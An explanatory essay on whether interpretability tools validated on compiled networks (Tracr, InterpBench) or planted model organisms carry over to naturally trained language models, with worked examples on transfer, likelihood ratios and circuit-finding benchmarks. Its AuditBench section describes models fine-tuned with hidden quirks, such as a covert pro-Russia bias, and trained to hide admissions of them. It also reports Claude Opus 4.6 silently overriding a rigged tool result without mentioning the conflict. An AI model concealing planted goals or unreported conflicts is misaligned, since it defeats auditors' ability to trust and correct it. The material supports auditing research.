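# Evidence that interpretability tools checked on known mechanisms also work on naturally trained models

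## Known mechanisms, natural mechanisms and how interpretability tools are checked

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Today it mostly studies language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers work on each position separately. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Training sets the weights, the fixed numbers that determine what each layer computes. Activations are the intermediate numbers the layers compute for a particular text. A *mechanism* is the internal computation by which a network produces a given behaviour,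 and an interpretability tool is a procedure for finding or describing mechanisms.

Interpretability tools are difficult to check on ordinary models because nobody knows what algorithms those models use. A tool may identify a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components that supposedly carries out some task. The circuit may be plausible and even predict some of the network's behaviour, but there is no known correct answer to compare it with. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that tests for circuits are hard to validate for the same reason, because one has to see whether they separate true circuits from false ones, and the true circuits of the models that matter are unknown. Careful analysis by hand does not guarantee a correct account either. One well-known account explained how models pick up patterns from their prompt using "induction heads", attention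 components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Later researchers found that this account needed changes even for small networks made only of attention layers.

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compare interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at any familiar shape. They propose *calibration*, which means trying a tool on cases where the answer is known to learn how often the tool is right.

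### Where test cases come from

A *compiled mechanism* is an algorithm that a person writes and a program translates directly into weights, with no training involved. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, is such a compiler. It accepts programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, the network design that language models use. Operations on single positions become MLP layers, and operations that gather information across positions become attention layers. The main worked example computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

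```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Suppose the input is a start-of-sequence marker followed by x, a, c, x. The compiled network stores 14 numbers per position, of which 12 encode the input and two hold the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP layer writes a 1 wherever the token is x, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second attention layer averages these values over the current and all earlier positions and gets 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The last MLP layer does nothing, and the network outputs the averages. A tool's account can be checked against these steps, and it is wrong if it attributes the averaging to the first attention layer instead of the second.

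Researchers create a *planted mechanism* by training a network towards one chosen behaviour, so they know that the behaviour exists. The resulting network is a *model organism* and the planted behaviour is its *quirk*. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 quirks in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one quirk per model. One quirk, "Secret Loyalty", is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which displayed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour as an observed trait of the model. Many of the models readily admitted their quirk when asked, so they used an automated attacker to draw out admissions, had another model rewrite the replies without the admission, and trained on the rewritten replies. This made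 admissions much rarer. An auditor then receives a model and a tool, and has to name the quirk.

Researchers know much less about a model with a planted behaviour than about a Tracr model. They know which behaviour was planted but not how the model computes it, because the weights came from training, not design. They also need to confirm that the model shows the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models under criteria registered in advance. A model had to show its quirk on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and that of an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B, had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviour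 more strongly than the original did, but that is a less demanding test, and some of the failures may come from the choice of prompts. Still, if a model hardly displays its quirk, a tool's failure to find it is little evidence about how well the tool works.

A *natural mechanism* is a computation that arose in ordinary training without anyone specifying it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The transcript is consistent with two explanations: the network may have computed 491 before calling the tool and later used the stored result, or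 it may have solved the problem again after the tool returned 492. Because nobody specified how the network should respond to the rigged tool, the correct explanation can't be looked up in a program or training file.

### What the tools take in and return

The simplest experiment on a network's insides is *ablation*, in which researchers overwrite a chosen component's activation on a prompt and measure the change in the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists the usual replacements: zero, the component's average value, a random value, or the value it takes on some other input. Different replacements can give different results on the same network. Researchers also commonly use ablation to test a proposed circuit's *faithfulness*, meaning whether the network still performs the task when they overwrite everything outside the circuit.

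*Activation patching* makes the replacement more informative. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as saving activations from a run on one input and writing them into a run on another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt but swaps in one activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation was enough to produce the Paris behaviour in this context. If nothing changes, the relevant information lies elsewhere. Researchers repeat the swap over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts, usually to produce a map of effects.

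A full map takes many runs, but *gradient attribution* can estimate it with far less computation. For a given prompt, it calculates how fast one output number, such as the score for "Paris", would change if each activation changed slightly. Multiplying that rate by the size of a proposed swap gives an approximate effect for every component at once. The approximation treats the network's response as a straight line, so it can be wrong when the swap is large.

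Other tools read activations without changing them. A language model's final step converts its last activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies this conversion to an activation from a middle layer and returns the highest-scoring tokens. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, corrects for how representations change from layer to layer. Both lenses output a list of tokens, and a reader has to guess what the list means.

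Superposition makes it hard to interpret an activation by asking what each of its numbers stands for. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a network that represents more features (properties of the input, such as the language of a text) than it has dimensions (separate numbers to store them in). *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours stored in two dimensions. Each colour is an arrow of length 1, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart, and is read off by projecting onto its arrow. Pure red then reads as 1 for red and −1/2 for both green and blue, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer. Red and green together read as 1/2 each, with −1 for blue, so the same step recovers the right colours at half strength. Neither of the two stored numbers stands for a colour, so inspecting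 them one at a time reveals little. The scheme works as long as few features are active at the same time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off in trained toy networks, where suppressing interference between features shrinks the true values. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks and called it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones.

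*Sparse autoencoders* are meant to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features by being trained to rebuild activations from only a few of them. Given an activation, it returns a short list of the active features and their strengths. The features have no names, so a person or a language model labels each one after looking at the texts on which it is most active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label that performs well on one body of text may fail on another. Attribution graphs combine these features with gradient attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output.

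An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in plain English, and answers in plain English, without using a dictionary. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came next. They then tested it on models that others had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. When asked about one such model's activations, the oracle could name the secret word, "tree". Secret words make a good test because they appear nowhere in the text. On easier questions, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can score well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that. Such answers reveal nothing about the model beyond its input.

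A *natural-language autoencoder* takes one activation and returns a few short paragraphs describing it, without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs from two copies of the model under study. One copy writes the description, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. The score is the fraction of variance explained, where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the training is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can grade the description directly. A description can allow good reconstruction and still contain false claims. For example, on a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific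 chronicle that the passage never mentions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of such false claims. They also found that long training can lower performance on some auditing tasks, so the reconstruction score seems an imperfect guide to how useful the descriptions are.

### How constructed cases differ from natural ones

Calibration on compiled networks is limited by how tidy those networks are. Tracr reserves separate dimensions for every variable, so there is no superposition. Gupta and colleagues add that most of the weights and activations are zero, and that the network uses only a small part of its activations for the task. A tool could do well by exploiting this tidiness and then fail on a network that lacks it. A sound tool could also fail on compiled networks if it depends on some property that only trained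 networks have. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

They also tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, using training to find the best way to share the space. For the letter-counting program, 6 dimensions did essentially as well as the original 14, and some variables ended up in superposition. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 where 1 would mean the same direction. The compiled version had marked each token's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed version appeared to store the position as a single number. Training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described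 it exactly, a difficulty that any such effort has to face. Gupta and colleagues instead train networks to follow a circuit fixed beforehand.

Planted cases start from a real language model, so the tidiness seen in Tracr models is less of a concern, but the way the quirk is added may make it too easy to find. Researchers usually take a finished model and train it further on data almost entirely about the quirk, which is called narrow fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this can leave unusual traces in the activations. A tool that reads these traces would find the quirk, but might find nothing in a model that learned the behaviour gradually, along with thousands of others. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *The Model Organism Lottery* that scores on model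 organisms can generalise only if the training does not make the quirk unrealistically easy to read.

We know the answers in compiled and planted cases because somebody put the mechanism or the behaviour there, which also makes these cases unusual. If a tool succeeds on mechanisms that people built, what further evidence would justify trusting it on natural ones, where nobody knows the answer?

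## What a claim of transfer says, and what would count for or against it

*Transfer* is the claim that what calibration showed about a tool also holds on natural mechanisms. Calibration can show, for example, whether the tool does better than other tools, how often it is right, and whether its high-confidence answers are more reliable than its low-confidence ones. Any of these might hold on natural mechanisms while the others fail, so it helps to state them separately.

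### Three strengths of transfer

Let C be a population of constructed mechanisms, either compiled or planted, and N a population of natural ones, such as the mechanisms behind one model's answers to arithmetic questions. Acc(A, C) is the share of mechanisms in C that tool A describes correctly, and Acc(A, N) is the same share in N. Researchers can measure Acc(A, C) but have to infer Acc(A, N).

*Ranking transfer* is the weakest claim. It holds if the better of two tools on constructed mechanisms is also the better one on natural mechanisms:

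```
if Acc(A, C) > Acc(B, C), then Acc(A, N) > Acc(B, N)
```

Suppose tool A is right about 90% of compiled mechanisms and 40% of natural ones, while tool B is right about 70% and 30%. The ranking has transferred, so a research group choosing between the two should still pick A. But A is wrong about most natural mechanisms, so its results there are too unreliable to act on.

*Accuracy transfer* requires the level to stay the same, within a margin fixed in advance:

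```
Acc(A, N) ≈ Acc(A, C)
```

If accuracy transfers to within the margin for both tools, and their accuracies differ by more than twice the margin, their ranking transfers too. Accuracy transfer lets a user predict roughly how many reports in a large batch will be wrong, but not which ones.

*Confidence transfer* is about individual reports. Many tools attach a score to each answer, or their users do. Write Err(A, C, c) for the share of wrong answers among those that tool A gives with confidence c. Confidence transfer requires this error rate to stay the same at every level of confidence:

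```
Err(A, N, c) ≈ Err(A, C, c) for every c
```

Accuracy can transfer when this fails. Suppose a tool gives 60 confident and 40 hesitant answers about 100 constructed mechanisms, and 57 of the confident answers and 23 of the hesitant ones are right. On 100 natural mechanisms it again gives 60 confident answers and 40 hesitant ones, but now 48 and 32 are right. Overall accuracy is 80% both times. The error rate of the confident answers, however, has risen from 5% to 20%, which is the same as for the hesitant ones, so the tool's confidence no longer means anything. An auditor who has one model and one alarming report about it needs confidence transfer. (Strictly, it guarantees accuracy transfer only if the tool is confident equally often on both populations. A tool that hesitates more on natural mechanisms could become less accurate overall while its confident answers stay reliable.)

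### The circle, in biology and in physics

The obvious argument for transfer assumes that constructed mechanisms resemble natural ones in every respect that affects the tool, and concludes that a tool that works on constructed mechanisms will also work on natural ones. Checking that assumption seems to require knowing what natural mechanisms are like, and anyone who knew that would have little need for the tool.

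Philosophers of science call this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. A drug's effect in rats is a guide to its effect in humans only if the two species process the drug alike, but a researcher who already knew how humans process it would not need the rats. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised the problem in the 1990s as an objection to drawing inferences about people from laboratory animals, and Daniel Steel took it up in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott suggests that many difficulties in research on language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation.

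The sociologist Harry Collins described a closely related problem in *Changing Order* (1985), using an example that involves calibration. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, faint disturbances predicted by Einstein's theory. His detector was a large aluminium bar that should vibrate as a wave passes. He reported about seven peaks a day, far more than cosmologists thought possible, and six other experiments found nothing. Either Weber's detector was recording noise or the other six were not sensitive enough. A good detector is one that gives the correct result, but the correct result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. Finding that out requires a good detector. Collins called this circularity the *experimenters' regress*.

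Some of Weber's critics tried to settle the matter by calibration. They sent electrostatic pulses into their bars, and the results seemed to show that their detectors were at least as sensitive as Weber's. Collins replied that such a check assumes a "near identity of effect" between the artificial pulse and the unknown signal, in a passage quoted in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's course slides on the chapter. One researcher did question that assumption, because the pulse acts on one end of the bar and a gravitational wave acts on all of it. He tried a small rotating bar as a better substitute. In his own summary of the chapter, Collins notes that Weber could have rejected substitutes of this kind too, since they work through the ordinary pull of a nearby moving mass. The same doubt could be raised about any substitute, because someone could still ask whether it resembled a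 gravitational wave.

The philosopher Allan Franklin disputed this account in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999) and gives his reasons at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*. The critics, unlike Weber, could detect pulses of known energy that they had inserted themselves. They also exchanged data and analysis programs, and still found nothing when they ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data. Weber had admitted a programming error that produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had once reported coincidences in data taken four hours apart. Franklin thinks the physicists had good reasons for their verdict, although no formal rule settled the dispute. He also considers the case unusual. In most experiments, he writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, the substitute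 signal is plainly adequate, and where that is doubtful, physicists work hard to establish it. For example, a new spectrometer should reproduce the known spectrum of hydrogen before anyone trusts it on an unknown substance.

Collins answered that he had never called the critics irrational or replication impossible, so he and Franklin seem to disagree mainly about how much the calibration proved by itself. Interpretability looks closer to Weber's case than to the spectrometer's. A spectrometer measures light both when it is calibrated on hydrogen and when it is used on an unknown sample, but compiled networks differ from trained ones in ways that could well affect a tool. For example, compiled networks lack superposition. Franklin's reply is still useful because, on his account, calibration was only one of several checks, and the others did not depend on the calibration pulses resembling a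 gravitational wave.

Collins also describes a case in which the regress hardly arose. Physicists building a new type of laser had great trouble getting it to work, but they could always tell whether it was working, even without a theory of the laser, because a working one could vaporise concrete. The nearest equivalent for an interpretability tool is a forecast of what a model will do under a new condition. Researchers can check the forecast against the model's output without knowing the mechanism, but a correct forecast confirms only one consequence of the tool's description.

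### Comparing only the stages that matter

Steel argues that researchers can avoid the circle because extrapolation does not require two systems to be alike throughout. They first work out, stage by stage, how the effect comes about in the system they can study. They then compare that system with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome.

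Suppose a chemical causes liver cancer in rats. The liver turns it into a reactive compound, the compound binds to DNA, and cells with damaged DNA multiply. Species may differ in how fast they neutralise the reactive compound, so that is the step to compare. Researchers can measure how much of the compound has bound to DNA in human tissue without knowing whether the chemical gives people cancer. If the chemical can cause cancer only by binding to DNA, this measurement also covers the earlier stages, because any earlier difference that matters must affect the amount bound.

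The same reasoning applies to an activation oracle that finds planted secrets. The network has to carry the secret in its activations strongly enough to stand out, the oracle has to turn those activations into words, and a reader has to draw the right conclusion. Planted and natural cases are most likely to differ in how much the secret stands out, because narrow fine-tuning can leave unusual traces. Researchers could measure this in an ordinary model, without knowing how it produces a behaviour, by comparing its activations on prompts that do and do not bring out that behaviour. If the signal is much weaker than in planted models, success on planted models is weak evidence that the oracle works on natural ones. A signal of about the same strength would remove one reason to doubt that it does.

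This reduces what researchers need to know about the target, but they still have to understand why the tool succeeds on constructed cases and guess correctly where natural cases might differ. Biologists know from long experience how rats and people differ, but interpretability researchers have no comparable survey of natural mechanisms, and they won't check for differences that nobody has thought of.

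### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Two position papers from 2026 are relevant to where to look for such differences. Both argue that interpretability researchers should state exactly what a causal claim is about and what it assumes before anyone asks where it generalises.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to specify three things. The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. The *intervention class* is the set of manipulations needed to estimate a causal effect. The *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart. The paper's running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, this shows that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the model uses that information. If overwriting the activations changes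 how often the model refuses, this shows that intervening there has an effect on the tested prompts. It does not show that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist on new kinds of attack. A claim that the model would have refused a particular prompt it answered, had its activations been different, is counterfactual and needs stronger evidence than an average effect over many prompts.

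Acc(A, N) has no definite value until someone specifies what counts as a correct description. A tool might transfer well for the claim that changing a component changes the output, but badly for the claim that the model computes the answer only in that component.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure depends on how literally readers take those words. They also point to transportability theory, a branch of causal inference about when an effect measured in one population holds in another. They list as an open question whether researchers could use it to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit will carry over to.

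*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the assumptions behind particular methods. Someone who uses activation patching to identify a circuit assumes that the circuit includes every causal route to the behaviour, that the patch does not switch on a parallel route that is normally dormant, and that the chosen score (say, the gap between the model's scores for two answers) captures the behaviour. These assumptions indicate which stages to compare in Steel's sense. Researchers can read every route in a compiled network off its program, but a naturally trained network may contain spare routes that nobody knows about, so patching could work perfectly on compiled networks and still mislead on trained ones. A better calibration set would include networks with spare routes built in.

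Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification", meaning that a good score on a check such as ablation does not establish that the proposed mechanism is the cause. They cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which patching what seemed to be the right direction in a model's activations changed its behaviour as expected, but activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect. Lin and Liu therefore ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

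Lin and Liu first audited ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They chose these papers by hand and do not offer them as an estimate for the whole field. A second audit found no such section in 30 papers, but the coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could easily have missed a section in the main text. The case for disclosure is so far a logical one, since neither position paper shows that claims with stated assumptions hold up more often. Joshi and colleagues leave prospective validation of their framework to future work.

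Some researchers would skip the theory and judge tools by whether they succeed on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the same task but fail on the real target. Researchers can quantify how far a result rules out such explanations.

### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of a result is the probability of that result if transfer holds, divided by its probability if transfer fails. A ratio of 10 means that the result is ten times as probable under transfer. A ratio of 1 means that it is no evidence either way. To update an opinion, one multiplies the prior odds by the ratio:

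```
odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio
```

Suppose people who use a tool on constructed models correctly predict the results of 90% of experiments. On natural models, either their accuracy transfers and they are again right 90% of the time, or the tool contributes nothing and they are right 60% of the time, which is their baseline without the tool. They make 20 predictions and seal them before anyone runs the experiments.

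Each correct prediction is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as probable under transfer. Each wrong one is 0.1/0.4 = 1/4 times as probable. If 17 are right and 3 wrong, the ratio is

```
1.5^17 × (1/4)^3 ≈ 15.4
```

so the result favours transfer by about 15 to 1. Someone who began at odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance of transfer) should now put the chance at about 79%. With 14 right and 6 wrong, the ratio is 1.5^14 × (1/4)^6 ≈ 0.071, which counts against transfer by about 14 to 1. Three predictions out of 20 are enough to reverse the verdict because mistakes should be rare if the tool is 90% accurate. Scores in between settle little: 16 right favours transfer by less than 3 to 1, and 15 right counts against it by a little over 2 to 1.

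The calculation treats the predictions as independent, but twenty predictions about slight variations of one prompt may succeed or fail together, and are then worth little more than a single prediction. It also considers only two possibilities, when the tool might partly transfer and be right 75% of the time. Seventeen correct predictions out of twenty favour 90% accuracy over 75% by only 1.4 to 1, so a result can be good evidence that a tool helps without being good evidence that its full accuracy has transferred.

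### Three questions to put to any test

A test can support transfer only if it could also have come out against it. A result that was equally likely whether or not the tools transfer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence either way. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a model that translates from English into Spanish, which marks gender. In its training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron is active whenever the translation comes out masculine. It might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men. Both explanations fit sentences like those in the training data perfectly, so adding more of them cannot decide between the two, but a sentence about a female doctor could. Tests of transfer have the same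 weakness when researchers write their explanation after seeing all the results, since they can adjust it until it fits. Researchers can prevent this by sealing their predictions before they see the results, provided that transfer and its failure lead to different predictions.

A tool's accuracy on natural models means little unless we also know how well the same predictors do on the same questions without the tool. In the example above, 17 correct predictions out of 20 were strong evidence because people without the tool were right only 60% of the time. If the experiments had been easy enough to guess that the baseline was 85%, the same 17 would have given a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, which is practically no evidence. Even 20 out of 20 would have favoured transfer by only about 3 to 1.

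Test results depend on how the mechanisms were chosen. Suppose that a third of the natural mechanisms in a model are legible, meaning simple or separable enough for present tools to describe, and that a tool leads to correct predictions 90% of the time on these and 45% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 60%. Researchers who test it only where it has produced a tidy explanation will mostly be testing legible mechanisms, and can expect about 18 correct predictions out of 20. By the earlier calculation, that result favours an accuracy of 90% over one of 60% by more than 90 to 1, although 60% is correct for the model as a whole. To avoid this, researchers can list the behaviours they want explained before applying the tool, draw the test cases from that list at random, and count the cases where the tool returns nothing usable.

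## Circuit-finding methods on compiled, semi-natural and ordinarily trained transformers

Ranking transfer is easiest to study for circuit-finding tools, because researchers have run the same tools on several kinds of network. These networks form a *naturalness ladder*, ordered from hand-built to ordinarily trained. Tracr's compiled networks are at the bottom. Above them are networks trained to follow a circuit chosen beforehand, then networks trained from scratch under a constraint that makes them easier to read, and finally ordinary language models such as GPT-2. Networks higher on the ladder are more like the models people want to understand, but researchers know less about what is in them, and ordinary language models have no known correct circuit to check a tool's results against.

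In this work, a circuit is a graph whose nodes are usually MLP layers and attention heads (the units that work in parallel within an attention layer). An edge means that one node's output feeds into another.

### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench, the semi-natural set of transformers, by extending a technique called *interchange intervention training*. An interchange intervention patches activations from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. The same swap can be made with a variable in a program. For example, the letter-counting program from Tracr returns 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 on the base x, a, c, x. If the variable `is_x` takes its values from the source a, a, a, x, the program returns 0, 0, 0, 1/4 instead. A transformer that follows the program should return the same numbers when the part assigned to `is_x` is swapped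 in the same way.

Training rewards the transformer for this. Let H be the program's graph and T the transformer. V is a variable in H, and parts(V) are the components of T assigned to it. Swap(M, b, s, V) is the output of M on base b when V takes its value from source s. The loss to be minimised is

```
plain loss = sum over b, s of  Loss( Swap(H, b, s, V), Swap(T, b, s, parts(V)) )
```

Training with this loss never swaps components that have no counterpart in the program, so they can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 by adding up three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The circuit node computes 3x + 2, the second node computes x, and the third computes −x. Because the last two cancel, the output is always right, even when the circuit node is swapped, and the plain loss is zero. But if the base input is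 1 and the source input is 5, swapping only the second node changes the output from 5 to 9. A tool that listed this node as part of the circuit would be marked wrong, although the node does affect the output.

The strict version adds a second loss. Let W be a component that is assigned to nothing:

```
strictness loss = sum over b, s of  Loss( correct output for b, Swap(T, b, s, W) )
```

The transformer now pays a penalty whenever swapping an outside component changes the answer. A third loss rewards correct outputs when nothing is swapped.

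InterpBench contains 86 transformers trained in this way. The circuits for 85 of them come from Tracr programs, and the last uses a simplified version of a circuit for *indirect object identification*. In that task, a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. The main evaluation covers 16 of the Tracr-based models, all trained until they passed every swap test on held-out data. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench models to test whether language-model agents can explain each component of a given circuit, because the source program provides the correct explanation.

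For the other Tracr-based models, Gupta and colleagues made the strictness loss harsher. The first version swapped one outside component at a time, so a network could keep backup components that took over only when something else was disturbed. The revised version gives each outside component a 50% chance of being swapped in each run, so several can be swapped together. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes backup components that natural networks may have.

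### How good the answer key is

Strict training mostly keeps components outside the circuit from affecting the output, as intended. In the 16 main models, swapping one of these components almost never changed the output, and in the worst case it did so on 9% of inputs. Replacing them one at a time with their average activation had similarly little effect in the strictly trained models. In networks trained with the plain loss, some components outside the circuit had large effects.

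Gupta and colleagues found less support for the known circuits when they used other interventions. When they set components to zero, some components outside the circuits had a large effect. In one model, which tracks opening and closing brackets, half of the outside components changed the output on at least 75% of inputs. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. When they replaced all outside components at once with their averages, two of the 16 models kept perfect accuracy, but several became much less accurate. The letter-counting model no longer gave any answer within 0.05 of the correct one, and 84% of its answers were within 0.25, which is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1.

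Overwriting many components at once can push any network into states it never normally reaches, so these failures don't prove the key is wrong. They do mean that the "true circuit" of an InterpBench model is specific to the kind of swap used in training. A method that uses a different replacement may lose points for reporting effects that are real under that replacement.

### The realism test

InterpBench can help show whether tools transfer to natural networks only if its own networks resemble natural ones in ways that affect the tools. On the letter-counting task, the strictly trained network's weight distribution was very close to that of an ordinarily trained network, while the compiled network's was far from both.

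Gupta and colleagues also compared how the networks respond to *ACDC* (automatic circuit discovery). ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the graph. It tests each edge by intervening on it and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Gupta and colleagues picked 11 tasks at random and, for each, ran ACDC at a range of thresholds on a compiled, a strictly trained and an ordinarily trained network. They then set every node that ACDC had rejected to its average value and measured the network's accuracy, which gave a curve of accuracy against threshold for each network. If two networks respond to ACDC in similar ways, their curves should rise and fall together.

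The strictly trained networks were consistently closer to the ordinary ones than the compiled networks were. In a more detailed comparison over five tasks, the average correlation with the ordinary network's curve was 0.86 for networks trained with the plain loss, 0.80 for strictly trained networks and 0.57 for compiled ones. Gupta and colleagues consider the gap between 0.80 and 0.86 too small to support a substantial claim, but it could mean that forcing a network to keep to its circuit makes it a little less natural.

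This is evidence that ACDC behaves similarly on the two kinds of network, but not that it found the right circuit in the ordinary networks, because nobody knows what their circuits are. An ordinary network trained to count letters may do so in a different way from the compiled one, and two accuracy curves can match even if ACDC kept different nodes in the two networks. Any two networks should also show some correlation, since accuracy tends to fall as ACDC removes more of a network. That may be why even the compiled networks reached a correlation of 0.57. The "natural" networks were also small transformers trained on a single algorithmic task, and for this test the strictly trained networks had the same architecture as the compiled ones rather than the one used in the benchmark.

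ACDC generally separated circuit from non-circuit components at least as well in Tracr's compiled networks as in InterpBench's strictly trained ones, and often better. A success rate measured on Tracr models would therefore have been too optimistic for InterpBench, and there is no obvious reason why accuracy wouldn't decline further on ordinarily trained models.

### How the ranking changed on InterpBench

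Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with four other methods. *Subnetwork probing* uses gradient descent to learn a mask that marks each node as in or out of the circuit, with a penalty for keeping many nodes. A variant learns a mask over edges. *Edge attribution patching* applies gradient attribution to edges, so it can score all edges in a few runs, whereas ACDC tests them one by one. *Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs, so it relies less on the response being linear.

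Each method can produce larger or smaller circuits, so the comparison uses AUROC, which covers all sizes. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

Conmy and colleagues, who introduced ACDC in 2023, found it about as good as subnetwork probing on a handful of tasks. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly ahead. Across the 16 models, a randomly drawn ACDC score was higher than a randomly drawn subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004). Against plain edge attribution patching, the figure was 91%. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

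These results don't establish that the ranking depends on how natural the test networks are, because several other things changed too. InterpBench had more cases, so it could detect a difference that the earlier tests were too small to show. It also had better reference circuits. Some of the earlier reference circuits had been worked out by hand in natural models. Gupta and colleagues checked the best known of these, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, and found that some nodes outside it had larger effects than some nodes inside it. They left the first MLP layer out of this check because the original study had not examined it, although swapping that layer changed the output almost every time.

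Node-based subnetwork probing does not score edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found if the method kept both of its nodes, which can add false edges. ACDC's advantage shrank from 74% against this version to 54% against the variant that scores edges directly, where 50% would mean no difference. Most of the gap between ACDC and subnetwork probing therefore seems to depend on whether the method works on nodes or edges.

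The way the networks were built may also have put gradient methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the strictly trained models, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every swap test. A network's output can be almost flat around each familiar input and still change steeply between two inputs. Plain edge attribution patching measures the slope at one input, so it would underestimate the effect of a swap in such a network. The version with integrated gradients also samples points in between, which may be why it did well. If ordinary networks have larger gradients, the plain version's poor results on InterpBench are partly an artefact of how the networks were trained, and it would be a mistake to drop the method because of them.

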